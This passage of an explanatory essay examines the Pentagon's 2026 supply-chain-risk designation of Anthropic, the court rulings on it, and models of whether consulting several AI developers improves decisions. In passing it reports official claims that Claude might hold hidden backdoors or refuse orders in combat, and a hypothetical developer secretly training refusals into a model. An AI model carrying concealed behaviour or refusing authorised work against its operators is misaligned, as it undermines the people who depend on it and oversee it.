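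The timing suggests that politics was not the whole explanation. Anthropic had already fought the administration over state regulation and hired Biden's officials when the Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement. Officials determined to punish the company for either could have declined to sign. The contract dispute also explains why the break came in February, when the deadline expired.

It does less to explain why the response was so severe. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as Amodei had suggested. Trump instead cut the company off from the whole government and called it "radical left" and "woke", while Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". In court the government argued that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected that argument in August, but the appeals court sided with the government in September.

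### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. The department also cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, CNBC reported. Hegseth's order had required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months.

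Early court decisions did little to stop the removal. Lin (2026) suspended the orders before her on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the other law. By September the administration was no longer fully united. Curi (2026) reported on 3 September that a top Pentagon official had reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BBC News reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, which had been part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform.

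On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview at length. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out other uses inside the department.

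### Two limits or more

Michael also claimed in the same interview that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", and he asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If he is right, Anthropic's description of two narrow exceptions is seriously misleading, because the terms would rule out much of what defence contractors do.

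The court records support Anthropic's description, at least for the terms in force when the relationship broke down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that in January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was less restrictive than its commercial policy. The Pentagon policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, but its opinion lists the same two prohibitions, according to Bot Mutiny. RedState, whose coverage is unfriendly to Anthropic, says that the company had permitted weapons development, which directly contradicts Michael.

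Michael's claim may have some basis in older terms. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the talks, so it must have started with more than two. The two sides may also define autonomous weapons differently. Software that picks targets and passes them to a drone might be battlefield management to the Pentagon and lethal autonomous warfare to Anthropic, depending on what a person has to approve. The ban might also affect a contractor that is still designing such a drone. But Michael gave no contract wording in the remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, and his broader description is hard to reconcile with either court's findings.

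### What the exclusion covers

Hegseth's announcement on X was much broader than the exclusion now in force. Taken literally, it would have barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon, such as writing software for a supermarket. Amodei said on 5 March that the formal letter banned Claude only "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, according to Gold. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* reports that contractors must certify that they are not using Claude on Pentagon projects.

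| Area | Original orders | After the September ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | Remove Claude within 180 days | Exclusion stands |
| Contractors' and subcontractors' work for the Pentagon | No Anthropic products | Exclusion stands |
| Contractors' other business | No commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin has blocked the ban |
| Civilian agencies | Stop all use | Lin has blocked the ban; agencies may choose Claude but need not |
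| Cyber work with Mythos | None specific to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April | Pentagon treats it as a separate matter |

Within days of Trump's order, civilian agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services had cut off Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders. Lin's rulings removed the ban, but agencies that have switched to another model have no duty to switch back.

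Mythos is the most awkward case for the Pentagon's position. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it for defensive work. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities. His distinction makes sense if the Pentagon is worried that Claude might refuse an order in combat, since scanning code for flaws carries little of that risk. It is much harder to reconcile with his March memo, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party" whose models might contain hidden backdoors.

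### The costs Anthropic claims

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It put the possible loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". It also said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the orders, and that one partner had replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. By September it was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to a Reuters report carried by Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

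These figures are Anthropic's own, and it had a reason to make them large because it was asking judges for urgent relief. The court estimate was a forecast of losses if every measure stayed in force. Lin suspended the broadest measures after a month, so the forecast does not measure what the surviving exclusion costs. Amodei had played down the damage on 5 March, when he told customers that the designation was narrow. That is consistent with the forecast, because he was describing the formal letter, while the large losses depended mainly on the wider bans.

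The stock-market listing puts an upper limit on how badly the dispute hurt the company. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, at a valuation that CNBC's interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, about 17 percent above the offer price. The next morning, they were trading at around $87 before the market opened. Investors knew about the exclusion when they bought, though nobody can say what they would have paid without it.

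## What US law says about excluding a supplier

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude in February 2026 with little legal risk. Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon on almost everything else, wrote that nobody disputes its freedom to choose an AI vendor. Anthropic's two lawsuits concern the further steps the government took, which the law restricts much more tightly.

### Declining, barring and punishing

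The government can decline to buy from a supplier by letting a contract lapse, ending it early or picking another product. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, may generally decide whom it deals with. Competition rules and the contract set some limits, but a supplier that loses the work has no general right to get it back.

Barring a supplier goes further than declining to award it a contract, because a company has no right to a federal contract but does have a right to be considered for one. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied that principle in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence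 and let it reply before listing it. To bar a supplier, the government therefore needs a law that authorises the bar and, except in an emergency, must follow a fair procedure beforehand.

Even an official who is otherwise free to let a contract lapse violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech if he does so because the supplier criticised him.

### The rule for contractors who speak out

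The leading case began with rubbish collection. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County in Kansas and often criticised the county's commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that contractors have First Amendment protection similar to that of public employees. A court now works through four steps:

1. The contractor shows that it spoke about a matter of public concern, which excludes purely private grievances.
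2. It shows that this speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the government's action.
3. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing if the contractor had stayed silent. Proving that it could have done so is not enough.
4. The government can also win by showing that its interest in getting its work done outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking.

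Under the fourth step, officials have more latitude with contractors than with ordinary citizens. A city cannot fine a resident for urging hospital staff to ignore their managers, but it might lawfully drop a contractor who did so while working at the hospital.

Umbehr already had a contract, and the Supreme Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Lin, has also applied the test to refusals to award contracts.

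Speech can be harder to separate from a refusal to deal. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raised that doubt about Anthropic's case soon after the company sued. If a caterer refuses to serve meat, the army may hire someone else, and the caterer cannot save its contract by publishing an essay on vegetarianism. The First Amendment protects the essay, but the third step lets the government rely on the refusal as a separate reason for ending the contract.

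### The two supply-chain laws

Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defence secretary may exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or command of forces. Congress created this power in the defence authorisation act for 2011 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The power does not extend to other agencies or to a defence contractor's unrelated business.

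The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across federal purchasing. Hickok explains that the Act gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. An agency can act sooner if it finds an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth made that finding on 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hickok adds that before this dispute, no court had interpreted either law and the government was not known to have designated a domestic company.

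Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company challenging a § 4713 exclusion must file directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Other kinds of claims generally cannot start in that court, so Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post on X in Lin's trial court in California. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Lin's decisions.

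| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defence secretary | Heads of federal agencies |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings needed | Exclusion is necessary and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same, plus a significant supply-chain risk |
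| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Who hears a challenge | A federal trial court, unless the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision, which bars review | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

### Lin's ruling

Lin decided the California case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She based her First Amendment ruling mostly on the officials' own words. Michael wrote in his memo that one reason to distrust Anthropic was that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and Hegseth accused the company in his post of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

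The government answered that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years while praising the company and giving it security clearance, and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Second, government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, in which case signing the contract would not have removed the danger.

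Hegseth's threat at the 24 February meeting fits the government's account better than Lin's. He threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses. In the undisputed account of that meeting, he did not tell the company to stop talking, and Amodei's public refusal came two days later. Lin's answer is that the government kept negotiating by email while Hegseth, after weeks of press coverage, moved towards a public punishment. That explains the rhetoric and the breadth of the penalties, but it explains less well why Hegseth made his threat depend on a contract term.

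Lin also held that the balancing step from *Umbehr*, which gives the government leeway as a customer, did not apply. In her view, the government had stopped acting as a customer when it told private companies not to deal with Anthropic and made a public example of it. She added that Anthropic would win even if the step applied, because officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin wrote that existing law already answered that question.

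Her reading of § 3252 is better supported than her finding about motive. The statute refers to an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a negotiation. She reasoned that if a stubborn supplier counted as an adversary, the statute would hardly limit the secretary at all. The D.C. Circuit later also treated § 3252 as the narrower of the two laws.

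The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

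Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had played no part or had taken only interim steps.

The judge held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. She said the terms would follow in a separate order, and she refused to delay the injunction by a week. The government had already appealed her March temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

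### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm but did not rule on whether the designation was lawful, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

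In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The ruling depended largely on the statute's words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the statute's references to sabotage and malice showed that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to passages of the opinion in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic controlled how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and its reasons for doing so are irrelevant.

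MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that this created a national security risk. The opinion cited Claude's earlier refusals and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

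This theory is more modest than Michael's original one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. Anthropic's lawyers mocked the change as "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification", quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. Still, the majority's version of the risk does not require Anthropic to be lying about its intentions, since a weapon that may not fire is dangerous whether its maker is hostile or conscientious.

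The majority's reading is too broad. Under it, every major developer manipulates its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The requirement that the risk be significant and the exclusion necessary protects the other developers. But the secretary makes those findings, and the government argued that courts owe the greatest deference to such predictions about national security.

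The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision. It considered the missing procedural steps harmless because, in its view, they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. On the First Amendment, it concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

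Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She had told the lawyers in May that the designation looked like "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Her dissent, as quoted by MeriTalk, said a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition, but her own words contradict this.

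Her account of what Congress intended is persuasive, but the wording supports her argument less. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and a court can reasonably treat that change as deliberate.

### Where the rulings conflict

Most of what the two courts decided is compatible. A company that is not an adversary under § 3252 may still be a person who could manipulate a product under § 4713. The D.C. Circuit was not asked to review Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, so its ruling leaves Lin's decision on them intact. This is little help to Anthropic's defence business because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the government had to win in only one court.

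The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. He signed both designations on the same day over the same dispute, so he is unlikely to have been punishing speech with one and responding to a contract refusal with the other. The courts differ partly because Lin considered the § 3252 designation alongside the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the worst insults, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 action. But Lin also found evidence of retaliation in the designation papers themselves.

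The two courts also disagree about notice. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own *Hesai* decision to hold that the Pentagon should have given notice before it acted, and she saw no emergency that excused it. The D.C. Circuit panel accepted notice given afterwards. Neither court has to follow the other. Any appeal from Lin goes to the Ninth Circuit, and if that court agreed with her, only the Supreme Court could resolve the conflict between the two appeals courts.

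### A quiet refusal and a public one

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both refuse to let the Pentagon use their models to choose targets without human approval. Alder tells only the contracting officer. Birch also publishes its reasons in a newspaper.

The Pentagon may lawfully drop both companies. It wants a model for the task and neither will supply one, so it would have dropped Birch even without the article. But if it keeps Alder and drops only Birch, their shared refusal doesn't explain the decision, and Birch has a strong claim under *Umbehr*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would not defeat that claim, since the majority rejected Anthropic's argument because it saw the refusal as the real reason.

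Whether the Pentagon may bar them depends on the statute. Under Lin's reading of § 3252, it can bar neither, because Alder's refusal is private but not covert, since the Pentagon knows about it. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713, it could bar both if it reasonably believed that they would train the refusal into their models. A developer that agreed to the task and then secretly trained its model to refuse would be at far greater risk of being barred under either law, because that is much closer to sabotage.

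Anthropic's case was difficult partly because Hegseth said no other vendor had raised the company's concerns, so the judges had to infer how he would have treated one that objected quietly. Lin relied on how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic before the dispute became public, when it accepted the same limits without calling them a security risk. The breadth of the penalties also supports her conclusion, because Anthropic's refusal could explain a decision to buy elsewhere but not an order to every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company.

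Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from both developers. It is a reason to bar them only if the Pentagon cannot avoid their models by buying from other suppliers, for example because another contractor has built one into its own product. Government lawyers raised the subcontractor problem with Lin. She replied that Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules appear to have ways of dealing with it.

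### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", The Vanguard USA reports. Anthropic also says that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

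A week later 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan from the Biden administration, filed a brief in support. They stressed that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. "[C]onclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext," they wrote (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The sequence is suspicious, but it cannot show which motive Pentagon officials were hiding, or whether they were just in a hurry. The America First Policy Institute filed on the Pentagon's side and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

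The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Full appeals courts rehear very few cases, but this argument is hard to accept because no court had interpreted § 4713 before this dispute and the law applies to all federal purchasing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of 20 November, when Morse made the prediction, the court had not announced a decision and the § 4713 designation remained in force.

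## Whether more points of view produce better decisions

The law leaves officials a lot of freedom over whom to buy from and whom to ask for advice, so they still have to decide whether hearing from several developers is worth the trouble. One argument that it is worth it concerns knowledge, not fairness to the companies, and has three premises:

1. Developers know things about AI models that officials do not.
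2. Different developers know, or notice, different things.
3. Officials can weigh what developers tell them, allowing for each company's interests.

If all three are true, an official who hears several developers should usually decide better than one who hears a single developer or none.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for listening to dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a dissenter may be right, or may be mostly wrong but hold a part of the truth that the majority lacks. Even a dissenter who is entirely wrong is useful, because people who never have to defend a belief forget the reasons for it. Mill also thought that people should hear an argument from someone who believes it. An official who asks a colleague to argue as a cautious developer would will probably hear a weaker case than the developer would make.

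But Mill was arguing against silencing people, and a company that officials ignore can still publish its views. He also didn't explain how to work out how many advisers an official needs or how different they should be. Mathematicians and economists have tried to answer those questions.

### What developers know

A developer knows how its model behaved in tests before release, how customers try to misuse it, and how much each safeguard reduces performance. Officials without this knowledge can make serious mistakes, such as Emil Michael's belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

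The government could try to learn all this without seeking developers' advice, but each alternative has limits. Government testers still need developers to give them access to the models, and a law requiring companies to hand over records produces only the records that officials know to ask for. The government could also hire engineers, but independent experts are scarce. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, point out that the people who best understand a new technology often work for the firms that hope to profit from it.

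The objection does show that developers' expertise is narrow. A developer may know how often its model mistakes a bus for a tank, but that gives it no special insight into military strategy or constitutional law.

### When a majority is reliable

Suppose an official asks several developers whether a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and accepts the majority's answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this method is reliable. His jury theorem assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right, that this chance is above 50%, and that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

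If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), that exactly four are right (36.0%), and that all five are right (16.8%).

Now suppose that in 60% of cases all five advisers repeat one shared view, which is right 70% of the time, so five are no better than one. In the other 40%, they judge independently and the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 83.7% = 75.5% of the time.

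Finally, suppose that each adviser is right only 40% of the time, because all of them misjudge questions that involve their common interest. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and adding more advisers lowers that figure further.

| Number of advisers | Independent, each right 70% of the time | Same, but all repeat one view in 60% of cases | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
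|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.5% | 31.7% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 82% | Approaches 0% |

Five independent advisers can be more reliable than a thousand who often repeat a shared view. The number of advisers therefore matters less than their independence, and neither helps if the advisers are usually wrong.

Independent judgements are hard to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same errors because they share evidence, concepts or methods. AI developers read the same research, train their models in similar ways and hire each other's staff. In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed a slowdown in response to a call Amodei had just made, so an official who counted four separate judgements would have overestimated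 the evidence.

Advisers can still be useful without being fully independent. Even in the middle column, asking five advisers is 5.5 percentage points better than asking one. Discussion makes advisers less independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it usually improves their judgement, because they learn what the others know. An official can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting each developer's written advice before bringing the developers together.

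The jury theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a model can help make a nerve agent. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Even if there is a correct answer to whether a machine should ever decide whom to kill, nothing about training AI models makes a company more likely to know it.

### Whether difference matters more than ability

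Officials usually make policy by improving a draft rather than by answering a single yes-or-no question. Hong and Page (2004) studied a problem closer to this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, 2,000 points lay on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver was a search rule with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value and stopped when none did. The next solver continued from there, and the group finished when no solver could find a higher value.

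Working as a group, the ten solvers that did best alone reached an average value of 92.56, while ten picked at random reached 94.53. The best solvers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. With groups of twenty, the random group's lead fell from about two points to about one.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. They assumed that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver can always find the best one, that at least one solver in the pool can improve any given solution short of the best, and that a single solver is best on average. Given these assumptions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers from a much bigger pool. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) lists further assumptions, including that all the solvers agree on what makes one solution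 better than another.

An additional adviser helps if they can make progress where the others are stuck, as a small example from Romaniega shows. There are four drafts of a rule, A to D, each better than the last. The best adviser can turn A into B and C into D, but gets stuck at B. A weaker adviser can only turn B into C. Together they always reach D, while two copies of the best adviser would still get stuck at B. A third adviser who can only turn A into B also differs from the best adviser, but would not help, because the best adviser can already make that change.

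The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. It assumes that the whole pool can always find the best solution and that the best solver alone cannot, so the whole pool predictably wins. The proof also needs unlimited copies of each solver. In her illustration, 50 random picks from a pool of six solvers will almost certainly include all six, while the best 50 of 10,000 random picks from the same pool will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver. Governments do not face a choice like this between real companies.

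Thompson also repeated the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. They did worse than the typical random group, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness, not diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) called her criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though he valued her point about randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) replied that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute shows that researchers need to measure diversity more carefully.

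Another criticism accepts the simulation's results but interprets them differently. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. But the solvers who did best on one landscape had no advantage on the next, so they had been lucky rather than expert, since a real expert does well on new problems of the same kind. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, skill carried over between problems and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups.

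Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes a study in which the prediction that diversity can beat ability held when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

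The theorem is therefore weak support for consulting more developers, especially when they disagree about values. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what a good outcome would be, so the theorem doesn't apply to their dispute. The research is more relevant when everyone has the same goal, such as stopping foreign spies from stealing a model. Even then, an official should look for a developer that has found a weakness the others missed, rather than assume an unusual company has found one.

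### Advice from companies with something to gain

Officials can ask for reasons, check evidence and ignore a company that knows little about the question, rather than simply counting votes. Suppose one developer has tested a model for some danger and is right 90% of the time, while four others are guessing and are each right 60% of the time. If all five err independently, a majority vote is right only 78.6% of the time. An official who recognises which developer has done the testing can do better by following that developer's advice.

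This makes a lone dissenter more valuable than the jury theorem implies, because one checkable fact can outweigh four opinions. It also makes bias less dangerous, since an official who knows that developers tend to misjudge a subject can discount their advice. But the official must now be a good judge, and one who already agrees with most of the developers may dismiss the dissenter as difficult, in which case hearing more views achieves nothing.

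The companies also know that officials are deciding whom to believe, and can shape their advice accordingly. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) models a decision-maker who consults two experts. Both experts know the truth, but each prefers a decision somewhat different from the one that is best for the decision-maker. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, unless both biases are extreme, and can even reveal information that neither expert would have revealed alone.

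Krishna and Morgan assume that the decision-maker knows each expert's bias. Karakoç (2022) found in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* that consulting one expert can be better than consulting two when the experts may be hiding extreme biases. In Krishna and Morgan's 1999 model, both experts also have the same information. Real developers have different test results and incident records, so a second company with the same bias may still contribute new facts.

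Callander and Li reach a more pessimistic result about competition. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow an innovation that could be harmful. New firms earn nothing unless the regulator approves it, so the regulator learns little from their support. The established firm's support is more informative because the firm already profits from the existing market. But it will only recommend an innovation that it expects to profit from, and it is less likely to profit when it has more rivals. The regulator therefore learns less as the number of firms grows, and may block beneficial innovations.

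Callander and Li's model assumes that a single firm wins the whole market and that the regulator cannot check what firms say. They mention advanced AI as an example of the innovations they have in mind, but exclude cases where firms can provide hard evidence. AI developers can often provide such evidence by handing over test results or the AI model itself.

Even evidence that officials can check may be incomplete. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that when parties provide verifiable information, a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competing sources. For example, an official who knows that a developer ran a test but didn't share the result can suspect that the result was bad. For decision-makers who don't know enough to notice such omissions, competition is not generally enough, though it is more useful when the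 parties' interests are strongly opposed, because each has a reason to reveal what the other left out. The US government's small testing centre is therefore important to the case for consulting several developers, since officials would struggle to spot what is missing without its expertise.

### Military limits, liability and licensing

Developers have opposing interests in limits on military use. Anthropic has staked its reputation on its two red lines, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of unrestricted use. OpenAI, Google and xAI have Pentagon business to protect, so they have a reason to understate it. Even if neither side is impartial, an official can learn from asking each to answer the other's evidence about, for example, how often a model picks the wrong target.

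Their interests are much closer on liability, which determines who pays when a model causes harm. Every developer would prefer to pay less, so if all five told an official that strict liability would destroy innovation, their agreement would be weak evidence of it. The same is true of licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before releasing a powerful model. Established companies would all like conditions they can easily meet, and could gain if the cost kept new competitors out.

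The companies are not completely united even here. Musk and OpenAI, for example, split over California's 2024 safety bill, and Meta might fear a licensing requirement more than its rivals do because it has let others download its models. But a sixth developer would probably add less to a debate about liability than an insurer, a business that relies on AI, or a lawyer for people whom a model has harmed. They also have their own interests, but these differ from the developers'.

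## Whether excluding a developer narrows the policy debate

Excluding a developer deprives officials of its point of view only if that view stops reaching them. A company that cannot sell to the Pentagon can still publish essays, lobby, advise other agencies and go to court.

Excluding a developer could still narrow the debate if people stop hearing from it, if other companies that agree with it keep quiet to avoid the same treatment, or if officials lose facts that only it had. In Anthropic's case, there is strong evidence that people still hear from the company, but weaker evidence about whether other companies have kept quiet or officials have lost information.

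### Whether people still hear Anthropic

On 23 September 2026, almost seven months after the designation, Amodei briefed the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that it could not ignore the executives "because they are right".

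But France convened that meeting, and the US opposed what the executives asked for. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI did not justify a pause or new global governance. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The briefing is good evidence that Amodei has an audience abroad, but we can learn little from it about his access to the US government.

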